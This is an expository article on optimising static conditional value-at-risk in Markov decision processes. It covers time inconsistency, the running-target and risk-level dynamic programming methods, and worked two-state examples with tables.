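# Dynamic programming for static CVaR: the risk-level method, its failure and the algorithms that remain

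## Static CVaR and why ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimise it

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the risk of an uncertain payoff by averaging its worst outcomes. At a risk level of 5%, the CVaR of an investment is its average result over the worst 5% of cases. The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) gave a practical way to optimise a portfolio for CVaR, and banking regulators have since adopted the measure. Engineers and computer scientists use it for robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where a good average does not make up for a rare disaster.

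Problems of that kind usually call for a sequence of decisions. Static CVaR applies the measure directly to the total that a decision-maker earns from start to finish, averaging the worst fraction of those totals. "Static" means that the assessment happens once, at the start, over whole runs. The objective is hard to optimise because dynamic programming, the standard method for sequential decisions, does not work on it. Dynamic programming starts from the end and solves one small problem per state. From 2015, many researchers relied on a repair that a 2023 counterexample refuted.

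### Markov decision processes and expected return

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a) and receives a reward r(s,a,s′). The run ends after T steps, and its return Z is the sum of the rewards. Many models shrink later rewards by a discount factor per step, but the examples below do not.

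A policy is a rule for picking actions. In the most general case, it can use the whole history, which Godbout and Durand (2025) define in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* as all the states and actions up to the current choice. A Markov policy uses only the current state and, when the horizon is finite, the step number. With ten states and two actions, there are about 10²⁶ possible histories after 20 steps, but only ten possible current states.

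An agent that wants the highest expected return can ignore almost all of them. Let V_t(s) be the largest expected reward that the agent can still collect from state s at step t, with V_T(s) = 0 at the end. Then

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\,\big].$$

The agent fills a table of 200 numbers in the ten-state problem, working backwards from the last step. Wherever it took a maximum, the best action is the one that gave that maximum.

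This recursion relies on the tower property of expectation, by which the expected return equals the average, over the possible next states, of the expected returns from those states. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) describe this property in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* by saying that the expectation "can be iterated". Improving the expected return from one next state never lowers the overall expected return, so the agent can optimise each state separately. Rewards already received add the same constant to the return of every continuation, so they don't change which one is best. Some Markov policy therefore always attains the highest expected return.

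### Value-at-risk and CVaR on a two-state example

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) includes an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each, and the run lasts one step. For now, each state has a single action. The action in s1 gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The action in s2 always gives a reward of 10.

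| Return | Start state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | s1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 10 | s2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | s1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

The recursion correctly computes the expected return as 25, the midpoint between the gamble's average value of 40 and s2's value of 10.

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least α. For the gamble, the VaR at α = 0.5 is 10. (Godbout and Durand use this lower quantile, while Hau and colleagues use the upper one. The two differ only when the probabilities of some outcomes add up to exactly α. At α = 0.2 the lower quantile is −50 and the upper one is 10, but CVaR is −50 under either convention.) VaR marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in it are. If the gamble's loss grew from 50 to 500, the VaR at α = 0.5 would still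 be 10.

CVaR averages over the tail. Formally it is the mean of the VaRs at all levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z]\,d\beta .$$

To compute static CVaR, one takes outcomes from the worst upwards until their total probability reaches α, then averages them, weighted by probability. At α = 0.5, the runs that pay −50 account for 0.2 of that probability and runs that pay 10 account for the remaining 0.3, so the static CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. If the loss were 500 instead of 50, it would be −194.

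The calculation counts only part of the probability at 10. A continuous distribution needs no such split, so its CVaR is the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. Here that average is −7.1, which is not the CVaR, because it includes every run that yields 10 or less, and those runs make up 70% of the total. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions like this one, which arise whenever a model consists of a finite list of scenarios.

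CVaR's sensitivity to the size of losses makes it less statistically robust than VaR. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that mixing an arbitrarily small probability of an extreme loss into a distribution can change CVaR by any amount, whereas VaR barely changes as long as that probability stays below α. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since this sensitivity is much of CVaR's appeal for someone worried about disasters.

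Two further formulas for CVaR matter more for computation than the definition does. The primal formula is a maximum over a target z:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\max_{z}\Big\{\,z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where (x)₊ stands for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise. In words: pick a target, take credit for it in full, then subtract the average amount by which returns fall short of it, divided by α. (This average shortfall below a target is a different quantity from "expected shortfall", the finance name for CVaR itself.) Raising the target by one unit gains 1 and costs the probability of falling short divided by α, so it pays to raise the target until a fraction α of the runs falls short. The best target is therefore the VaR. In the example at α = 0.5, only the runs that pay −50 miss a target of 10, each by 60, and the formula gives 10 − (0.2 × 60) / 0.5 = −14.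 A target of 0 gives −20 and a target of 100 gives −50.

The dual formula is a minimum over reweighted probabilities. If outcome xᵢ has probability qᵢ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\min_{\xi}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\xi_i\,x_i\;:\;0\le \xi_i\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \sum_i q_i\,\xi_i=1\Big\}.$$

CVaR is also the lowest expected return an adversary can produce by shifting probability towards the bad outcomes, if no outcome's probability may be multiplied by more than 1/α. At α = 0.5 the adversary doubles the probability of −50 from 0.2 to 0.4, puts the other 0.6 on the return of 10 and leaves nothing on 100. The expected return is then 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14 again. Godbout and Durand call 1/α a "perturbation budget". At α = 1 the adversary can change nothing and CVaR is the plain mean, while as α approaches 0 the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. CVaR therefore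 covers the range between two older approaches to control, which Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call the risk-neutral and the worst-case paradigms.

### Conditional values do not combine

Suppose the agent runs the backward recursion with CVaR in place of the expectation, keeping α = 0.5 throughout. From s1, the worst half of the gamble consists of the −50 outcomes, which have probability 0.4, and a further 0.1 of probability from the wins of 100. Its CVaR is (0.4 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100) / 0.5 = −20. From s2, the CVaR is 10. The agent must then combine −20 and 10 into one value for the start.

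Averaging the two states' CVaRs, as one would with expectations, gives −5. Applying CVaR to them again gives −20, because s1 alone makes up the worst half. The true static CVaR is −14.

The average is too high because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes at s1 includes some wins of 100, and none of those wins is in the worst half of all runs. The value of −20 is too low because it leaves out s2, which accounts for most of the worst half. The worst half contains 40% of the runs through s1 and 60% of the runs through s2, so no rule that uses the same 50% in both states can reproduce it.

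Applying CVaR at every step defines a different objective, nested CVaR, for which Bäuerle and Glauner derive a backward recursion and prove that a Markov policy is optimal. Nested CVaR is not the average over the worst fraction α of whole runs, and optimising it can make an agent far more cautious. In an example from Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent with α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5.

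### Plans that the agent would not carry out

So far the agent has had no choice of action. Following Hau and colleagues, we add a second, safe action in s1 that gives a reward of 0 with certainty, and set α = 0.7.

At the start, planning the safe action is clearly better than planning the gamble. With the safe action, returns are 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the worst 70% of runs average (0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ 2.9. With the gamble, the worst 70% consists of the runs that return −50 and the runs that return 10, and the average is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ −7.1.

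If the agent reaches s1 and recomputes the best action from there with the same α, it abandons its plan and gambles. The worst 70% of the gamble's outcomes include all the losses and half of the wins, so the gamble's CVaR is (0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 ≈ 14.3, while the safe action is worth 0.

| CVaR at α = 0.7 | Gamble in s1 | Safe action in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from the start | −7.1 | 2.9 |
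| Seen from s1 | 14.3 | 0 |

This is called time inconsistency. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, define a policy as time consistent if and only if the agent will implement the decisions it has planned. The example breaks the recursion's assumption that a plan at least as good in every state the agent can reach is also at least as good at the start. The two plans are identical in s2 and the gamble looks better in s1, but the gamble is worse at the start. This cannot happen with expected return. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that a risk measure can be computed by backward recursion if and only if such reversals cannot occur.

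Re-optimising makes the agent bolder in this example, but it can also make it more cautious. In a two-stage problem of Gagne and Dayan with α = 0.1, a plan with a risky second choice has a CVaR of 0.7 at the start, against 0 for the safe alternative. Once the agent reaches the second choice, the risky option has a CVaR of −2 and the safe one still 0, so the agent switches to the safe option. Rudloff and colleagues found the same pattern in a portfolio problem where the investor gives equal weight to expected wealth and CVaR, with CVaR taken over the worst 5% of cases. A risky asset either doubles or halves in each of two periods. The optimal plan puts half the money in the risky asset at first, and all of it after a rise. Even if the asset then fell, the investor would be no worse off than after a fall in the first period, so the extra risk does not affect the worst case. But an investor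 who solves the problem again after the rise moves everything into the safe asset.

There are arguments both for re-optimising in s1 and for keeping to the original plan. Shapiro argues in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (2008) that optimality at each state should not involve states which can no longer occur. Static CVaR violates this rule. If s2 paid 200 instead of 10, the best plan at α = 0.7 would be to gamble in s1, with a CVaR of 85.7 against 57.1 for the safe action. The best action in s1 therefore depends on the reward in s2, a state the agent did not enter. Rudloff and colleagues note that a policy which keeps to the original plan can be criticised on the grounds that its later objective makes no economic sense. But someone responsible for the distribution of outcomes over whole runs, such as the operator of a large fleet of vehicles,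 has good reason to want the plan carried out. With the original reward of 10 in s2, an agent that re-optimises in s1 lowers the operator's CVaR from 2.9 to −7.1.

Using other risk measures at each step does not remove the conflict. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) shows this for finite scenario trees and coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. Coherent measures, which include CVaR, satisfy a standard set of axioms, among them that diversification never adds risk. A chain of such one-step measures yields a measure of the same class only when the result is the expectation or the worst case, so static CVaR cannot be written as such a chain except at the levels where it equals one of these. Beiglböck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming coherence. They give a new proof of a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that needs only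 two periods. Under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure whose initial value depends only on the distribution of the final total must be entropic, which means that it averages an exponential of the outcome and then takes a logarithm.

They explain that such a measure does not depend on when uncertainty resolves. If the agent in the original example learned nothing about its start state until the payment arrived, the static CVaR at α = 0.5 would still be −14. Nested CVaR would change from −20 to −14, because there would be only one step at which to apply it.

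### What the current state leaves out

The primal formula shows what goes wrong in s1. At the start, with α = 0.7, the best target is 10. The gamble falls short of that target by 60 with probability 0.4, or by 24 on average, while the safe action falls short by 10, so the safe action is better. An agent that re-optimises in s1 also chooses a new target, which is 100 there, so it judges the actions by a different objective from the one it had at the start.

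Holding the target fixed is not enough, though, because the agent must also know how far it has come. Take a variation on the example, again with α = 0.7. With probability 0.1 the agent loses 100 and then enters s1, with probability 0.4 it enters s1 without a loss, and with probability 0.5 it goes to s2 and earns 10. The choices in s1 are the same as before. Four plans are possible, since the agent may act differently depending on whether it has just lost 100:

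| After the loss of 100 | Without the loss | Static CVaR at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Safe | −5.7 |
| Safe | Safe | −11.4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | −13.7 |
| Safe | Gamble | −19.4 |

The best plan gambles after the loss and plays safe otherwise. After losing 100, the agent ends up in the tail whatever it does, since even a win of 100 only brings its total back to 0. All of those runs count in full, so the agent should maximise their average, and the gamble raises it by 40. Without the loss, the gamble would only create new bad outcomes. Both situations are the same state s1, so a Markov policy cannot tell them apart, and the best CVaR it can achieve is −11.4. Choosing at random in s1 does not help, because CVaR is convex in the distribution of returns, so a mixture of two plans never has a higher CVaR than the better of the two.

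The optimal policy therefore has to depend on more than the current state, but tracking the full history would bring back the 10²⁶ cases that dynamic programming exists to avoid. One extra number, carried along with the state, might be able to replace the history. Gagne and Dayan describe one candidate, a risk level that changes after each transition. In their two-stage problem it rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the second choice, where the agent judges the risky option by its average and so keeps to the plan. Godin (2016) proved, up to technical conditions, that static CVaR is time consistent with respect to a conditional CVaR whose level varies in this way. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites this result but adds that deriving the sequence of levels is non-trivial. It is difficult because the right level in a state depends on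 the policy. In the two-state example at α = 0.7, the worst 70% of runs contains 40% of the runs through s1 if the agent gambles there, and all of them if it plays safe. Researchers have built dynamic programs that use either the part of the target still to be earned or the current risk level as the extra variable.

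## Two ways to restore dynamic programming, 2011 to 2016

### Tracking the part of the target still to be earned

The target-based method came first, in Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (2011), which started from the primal formula. Once the target z is fixed, the agent can influence only the average shortfall E[(z − Z)₊], which it should minimize. This is an expectation, so the tower property applies.

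A run's shortfall depends on its whole return, though, and is not a sum of separate rewards. Bäuerle and Ott therefore add the remaining target to the state. An agent that starts with a target of 10 and loses 100 needs 110 from the rest of the run, and it makes no difference how it came to need that much. Let W_t(s,z) be the smallest average shortfall that the agent can achieve from state s at step t if it still needs z. At the end W_T(s,z) = (z)₊, and before that

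$$W_t(s,z)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}\big(s',\,z-r(s,a,s')\big).$$

This is the ordinary backward recursion on a larger state. (Bäuerle and Ott write it in costs and for more general state spaces.) With a discount factor γ, the agent subtracts the reward and then divides by γ, because rewards from the next step onwards count for less:

$$W_t(s,z)=\gamma\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}\Big(s',\,\frac{z-r(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Big).$$

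With γ = 0.9, an agent that needs 10 and earns 1 still needs 9 in today's units. That is 9/0.9 = 10 in the next step's units, so its target is still 10.

In state s1 of the two-state example, the agent chooses between a gamble (−50 with probability 0.4, otherwise 100) and a safe 0. If the agent needs an amount z between 0 and 100, the gamble falls short only after a loss, by z + 50, so its average shortfall is 0.4(z + 50). The safe action always falls short by z. The gamble therefore has the smaller average shortfall when z is above 33.3, and this also holds when z is above 100.

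This rule produces the best plan in both of the earlier problems with α = 0.7, and the best target is 10 in each. In the original problem, the agent reaches s1 needing 10 and plays safe. In the variation where the agent may lose 100 on the way, it needs 110 after the loss and gambles, with an average shortfall of 70. Without the loss, it needs 10 and plays safe. The resulting CVaR is 10 − (0.1 × 70 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ −5.7, the value of the best of the four plans.

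When the remaining target exceeds the most the agent could still earn, as it does after the loss, the shortfall is the target minus the return, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return. If the agent is already certain to reach its target, every action gives a shortfall of zero, so all actions are equally good under this objective.

### Why the method is exact

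The proof has two parts. One shows that the agent may choose the target before the policy. Writing Z^π for the return under policy π,

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]&=\max_\pi\max_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z^\pi)_+\big]\Big\}\\&=\max_z\max_\pi\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z^\pi)_+\big]\Big\}\\&=\max_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z^\pi)_+\big]\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

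The searches over policies and targets both maximise the same expression, so their order does not affect the answer. Swapping them requires no convexity or other special property of the problem. For any α below 1, a best target z exists because the expression is continuous in z and falls without limit as z goes to plus or minus infinity.

The other part shows that the recursion finds the smallest average shortfall among all policies, including those that use the full history. This is clear at the last step. Suppose that W_{t+1} is correct for every state and every remaining target. If the agent takes action a at step t and moves to s′, it still needs z − r(s,a,s′), and the least average shortfall it can achieve is W_{t+1}(s′, z − r(s,a,s′)). Using the earlier history cannot lower this, because given s′, the history does not affect the transition probabilities and affects the shortfall only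 through the amount still needed. Averaging over s′ and choosing the best action gives W_t. Bäuerle and Ott therefore call the remaining target a "sufficient statistic" for the history. To follow the policy, an agent only has to keep a running total of its rewards.

The result extends to infinite horizons if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Bäuerle and Ott show that each pass of the recursion shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions W to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated passes converge to a single solution. The optimal action then depends on the state and the remaining target but not on the step number.

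The method also helps explain time inconsistency. Bäuerle and Ott point out that an agent could express its attitude to risk by choosing a target instead of a risk level. Such an agent never has a reason to revise its plan, because the plan stays optimal for the remaining target whatever could have happened on other branches. For example, an agent that needs 10 in s1 plays safe whatever the reward in s2. That reward matters only at the start, when an agent with a given α chooses its target. In the earlier case where the reward in s2 was 200, the agent's best target is 200, so it gambles in s1.

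### What the running-total method costs

The remaining target is a continuous variable, even when the MDP has finitely many states. If rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, the agent can list the possible totals. With arbitrary rewards or a discount factor, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a computer has to approximate W on a grid.

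The outer search over targets adds to the work. Bäuerle and Ott call the practical computation "quite hard", since each target they try means solving one MDP, and the function they must optimise can have several peaks. The two-state example has two peaks at α = 0.8:

| Target z | Best action in s1 | Average shortfall | Value at α = 0.7 | Value at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
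| 10 | Safe | 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 33.3 | Either | 28.3 | −7.1 | −2.1 |
| 100 | Gamble | 75 | −7.1 | 6.3 |

A search that starts near 10 and moves uphill would stop there and miss the better plan of gambling. But raising the target by one unit never raises the value by more than one unit, so an agent that knows W exactly and tries targets spaced δ apart loses at most δ.

Uğurlu (2015), in *Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, proved that optimal policies exist for infinite-horizon problems with possibly unbounded costs. Uğurlu chose the target heuristically in advance, which avoids the search, but a policy that minimises the shortfall below a preset target may not be optimal for a given α.

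The search also produces a policy specific to one risk level. Bäuerle and Ott illustrate this with a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, betting any whole number of units on each and winning with probability 0.8. They computed optimal policies for twelve risk levels and simulated each 100,000 times. The policy for α = 0.025 never bets and keeps the 5 units, while the policy for α = 0.877 bets everything in every game and ends with either 0 or 160. At α = 0.877, betting everything has an estimated CVaR of 36.9, compared with 18.2 for the policy computed for α = 0.623. At α = 0.623, the CVaR of betting everything falls to 0, because the gambler is ruined about two times in three, while the policy computed for that level achieves 14.7.

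The function W does not depend on α, however, so an agent that has computed W for every target needs only a new outer search when α changes. Bäuerle and Ott obtained their twelve policies this way.

### Splitting CVaR by risk level

Pflug and Pichler took the other approach in *Multistage Optimization*, a preprint of November 2011, and let the risk level change during the run. In a second paper, they extended the result from CVaR to other coherent risk measures. They circulated a first version in May 2012 and published the journal version in 2016 as *Time-consistent decisions and temporal decomposition of coherent risk functionals*.

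Take any fixed policy, and let p_s be the probability that the next state is s (or, in the two-state example, that the run starts in s). The risk-level decomposition is the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \zeta_s\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}\big[Z\mid s\big],$$

where the weights ζ must satisfy

$$\zeta_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_s\zeta_s=1,\qquad \zeta_s\le\frac{p_s}{\alpha}.$$

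The static CVaR is a weighted sum of the CVaRs in the next states, each at its own risk level αζ_s/p_s, with the weights chosen to minimize the sum. The last constraint keeps every new risk level between 0 and 1.

For finite spaces the proof needs only the dual formula, and Hau and colleagues give a short version. Suppose that, once the run is in state s, outcome i has probability q_{i|s} and return x_{s,i}. Its overall probability is p_s q_{i|s}. The adversary in the dual formula replaces these probabilities with new ones, η_{s,i}, that add up to 1 and satisfy

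$$0\le\eta_{s,i}\le \frac{p_s\,q_{i\mid s}}{\alpha}.$$

Let ζ_s be the total new probability of state s, the sum of η_{s,i} over i. Adding up the upper limits within a state gives ζ_s ≤ p_s/α, the constraint in the theorem. If ζ_s is positive, the adversary's choice splits into two factors, η_{s,i} = ζ_s χ_{i|s}, where χ_{i|s} is the new probability of outcome i within state s. In terms of χ, the upper limit becomes

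$$\chi_{i\mid s}\le\frac{q_{i\mid s}}{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}.$$

This is the constraint in the dual formula for a CVaR at level αζ_s/p_s. Once the adversary has fixed the weights ζ, its choice of χ in one state does not restrict its choice in another, so it can minimise in each state separately. The lowest expected return it can reach within state s is the CVaR at that level, which enters the total with weight ζ_s. A state with ζ_s = 0 contributes nothing. Conversely, any weights and within-state probabilities that meet these constraints combine into a valid η. Minimising over ζ and then within each state therefore gives the original minimum, which proves the theorem.

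The new risk level, αζ_s/p_s, is the fraction of runs through s that belong to the worst α of all runs. Those worst runs have total probability α, and at the minimum a share ζ_s of that probability passes through s. The worst runs through s therefore have probability αζ_s, while all runs through s have probability p_s.

In the two-state example at α = 0.5 with the gamble fixed in s1, the worst half of runs contains all the losses, with probability 0.2, and runs through s2 with probability 0.3. The weights are therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The new levels are 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.4 in s1 and 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.6 in s2. At level 0.4 the gamble's CVaR is −50, the average of its losses alone, and s2 is worth 10 at any level. The sum is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14, the correct static CVaR. Other weights give higher values:

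| Weight on s1 | Level in s1 | CVaR of the gamble | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −50 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −50 | −14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −20 | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The weights equal the risk levels here only because α equals the probability of each state. The row with weight 0.5 gives the plain average of the two CVaRs with the level left at α. That average came out too high earlier, and the theorem explains why such an average can never be too low. The adversary can always set each weight to the true probability p_s, which leaves the risk level at α in every state, but it usually has a better choice.

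Over several steps, one applies the theorem again from each new state. If v_t(s,y) is the CVaR at level y of the rewards still to come, and the fixed policy takes action a in state s at step t, then without discounting

$$v_t(s,y)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\zeta_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s')+v_{t+1}\Big(s',\,\frac{y\,\zeta_{s'}}{p(s'\mid s,a)}\Big)\Big],$$

where the weights obey the same constraints with y in place of α. The risk level rises on branches with more than their share of bad outcomes and falls on the others, but its average over the next states, using the true probabilities, never changes. In the example, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. A process with this property is a martingale. In a companion paper, *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011), the same decomposition leads to the conclusion that one has to give up a constant "risk profile" and accept one that varies over time.

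### Comparing plans at the new levels

The changing levels can undo the preference reversals that made static CVaR hard to optimise. The manuscript version of Pflug and Pichler (2015) gives an example with two plans and α = 2/3. The run reaches one of two states with equal probability, and each state then has two equally likely outcomes. The rewards under plan A are −59 or −11 in the first state and −59 or −7 in the second. Under plan B, they are −52 or −28 in the first and −60 or 0 in the second.

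| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR at α = 2/3 | −47 | −49 |
| First state, unchanged level 2/3 | −47 | −46 |
| Second state, unchanged level 2/3 | −46 | −45 |
| First state, new level 5/6 | −39.8 | −42.4 |
| Second state, new level 1/2 | −59 | −60 |

A is better overall, but B looks better in both states at the unchanged level. At the new levels, A is better in both states.

The new levels come from the worst-case weights for plan A, so someone has to evaluate A before using them. Pflug and Pichler write that their conditional risk measures depend on the problem itself and "do not constitute an a priori rule".

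Levels computed for plan A also cannot show that plan B is better, only that it is no better. If B is no better than A in every state at A's levels, then B's weighted sum under A's weights is at most A's CVaR. B's own CVaR is the minimum over all weights, so it is also at most A's CVaR. But if B is better at A's levels, it may still be worse overall, because the adversary may choose different weights that hurt B more.

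This happens in the two-state example at α = 0.7, where the level in s1 is 1 if the agent plans to play safe and 0.4 if it plans to gamble. At level 1 the gamble is worth 40, its average, and the safe action is worth 0, so the agent would switch to the gamble, which would lower its static CVaR. At level 0.4 the gamble is worth −50, so the agent would switch back, and it could go on switching forever.

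*Multistage Optimization* includes a similar algorithm, which alternates between finding the worst-case weights for the current decisions and improving the decisions for those weights. Pflug and Pichler warn that it may not converge, but argue that each round brings an improvement. The two-state example shows that this argument does not hold for an agent choosing between two separate actions.

### A theorem about a fixed policy

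The decomposition theorem requires that the policy does not react to the weights, because the minimisation compares different reweightings of the single distribution of returns that the policy produces. Suppose instead that the agent gambles in s1 if its current risk level is high and plays safe if it is low. Each trial value of ζ then implies a different level in s1, possibly a different action, and so a different set of probabilities q_{i|s}. The proof then fails because it holds these probabilities fixed while the adversary chooses ζ. Hau and colleagues similarly say that the theorem covers policies that take the same action, or randomise in the same way, after a given history, whatever weights the adversary is considering.

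The weights must depend on the policy, because each policy has its own worst outcomes. This method can still find the best policy by evaluating every policy with its own minimisation, but there are far too many policies for that. Dynamic programming would instead have to choose the best action in each state and at each level before the adversary has chosen the weights.

Pflug and Pichler did derive a recursion of this kind in *Multistage Optimization*, for an objective that adds a multiple of CVaR to the expected outcome. They swap the maximisation over decisions with the minimisation over weights. Unlike the swap in the running-total method, this one reverses the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can change the result. They justify it with Sion's minimax theorem, which says the order does not matter if the objective is concave in the decisions and convex in the weights, and the sets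 of choices are suitable. They therefore assume that decisions come from a convex set and that the outcome is concave in the decisions.

Portfolio problems can meet these assumptions. An investor who puts half the money into each of two assets receives the average of their payoffs in every scenario, and the CVaR of that average is at least the average of the two CVaRs. An agent in a finite MDP has no such intermediate action. It can flip a coin between the gamble and the safe action, but this mixes the two return distributions without averaging the payoffs. CVaR is convex in such mixtures, whereas Sion's theorem requires concavity. The 2015 manuscript does not contain the recursion, and Pflug and Pichler leave the implications for stochastic optimisation to "a separate discussion".

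The risk level can also carry less information than the remaining target. In the variation with the possible loss of 100, the best plan gambles in s1 after the loss and plays safe otherwise. Under that plan, all runs through s1 end up among the worst 70%, with or without the loss, so the risk level in s1 is 1 in both cases. An agent that knew only its state and this level could not tell which action to take, whereas an agent that knew the remaining target could, because the two cases have different targets, 110 and 10.

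### The appeal of a variable between 0 and 1

Despite these restrictions, the risk level looked more convenient to compute with than the remaining target. Hau and colleagues report that researchers considered the running-total method inefficient in practice because its state space is continuous. The range of the remaining target also depends on the size of the rewards, the horizon and the discount factor. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns can be anywhere from −100 to 100. The risk level is continuous too, but it is "naturally bounded" between 0 and 1, so one grid can serve for any problem.

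It also gives a better-behaved minimisation. By the definition of CVaR as a mean of VaRs,

$$y\,\mathrm{CVaR}_y[Z]=\int_0^y \mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z]\,d\beta .$$

The slope of this function at y is the VaR at level y, which never decreases as y grows, so the function is convex. With y_s = αζ_s/p_s, the sum in the theorem equals the sum over states of p_s · y_s CVaR_{y_s}[Z | s], divided by α. This is a combination of such functions with positive coefficients, so it is convex in the weights and any local minimum is the global one. In the table for the gamble, the sum falls until the weight on s1 reaches 0.4, then rises. The search over targets in the running-total method has no such guarantee, because its objective can have more than one peak, as it does at α = 0.8.

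Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, saw further advantages in a method based on the risk level. An earlier algorithm based on the running total had to solve a non-convex problem through a series of approximations, and its developers could show only that it converges in the limit. Chow and colleagues expected the risk-level method to be much simpler and to have explicit error bounds. They also expected a single computation to give the optimal policies for all risk levels and initial states, without a separate search over targets.

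Some of these advantages were smaller than they seemed. A complete table of W also covers all risk levels, though each level needs its own outer search. Bounded rewards also limit the useful range of the remaining target, since outside that range the agent either maximises the average return or has nothing left to decide. The convexity concerns the adversary's problem for a fixed policy and does not by itself make the best policy easier to find. Chow and colleagues note that the decomposition theorem "concerns a fixed policy" before they extend it to a value iteration that chooses the best action at every state and risk level.

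## The 2015 value iteration over state and risk level

### How one update works

The algorithm fills a table V(s,y) with an entry for every state s and every risk level y between 0 and 1. Each entry should equal the highest CVaR at level y that any policy can achieve from s, so the entry for the start state and y = α should give the optimal value of the agent's problem.

To update an entry, one considers each action in turn and lets an adversary change the probabilities of the next states. Chow and colleagues describe the adversary's choice by multipliers ξ(s′) on the transition probabilities. The weights in the decomposition theorem are then ζ = pξ, and the new risk level in s′ is simply yξ(s′). In rewards, the update is

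$$V_{\text{new}}(s,y)=\max_a\ \min_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the multipliers must satisfy

$$0\le\xi(s')\le\frac1y,\qquad \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')=1.$$

For each action, the adversary picks the multipliers that make the result as bad as possible. The agent then takes the action with the best of these results. (Chow and colleagues write the update in costs, so their agent minimises and their adversary maximises.)

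At y = 1 the update is the ordinary recursion for the expected return, and as y approaches 0 it becomes worst-case control. In between, 1/y is the adversary's remaining budget. If the adversary starts with a budget of 1/α = 4 and doubles the probability of the first transition, y rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the budget falls to 2. The discount factor does not affect y, whereas the running-total method has to rescale its target at every step to account for discounting.

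State s1 of the two-state example, with its gamble and its safe action, shows what the table looks like. The run ends after the action, so each action's value is just its CVaR:

| Risk level y | Gamble | Safe action | V(s1,y) | y·V(s1,y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

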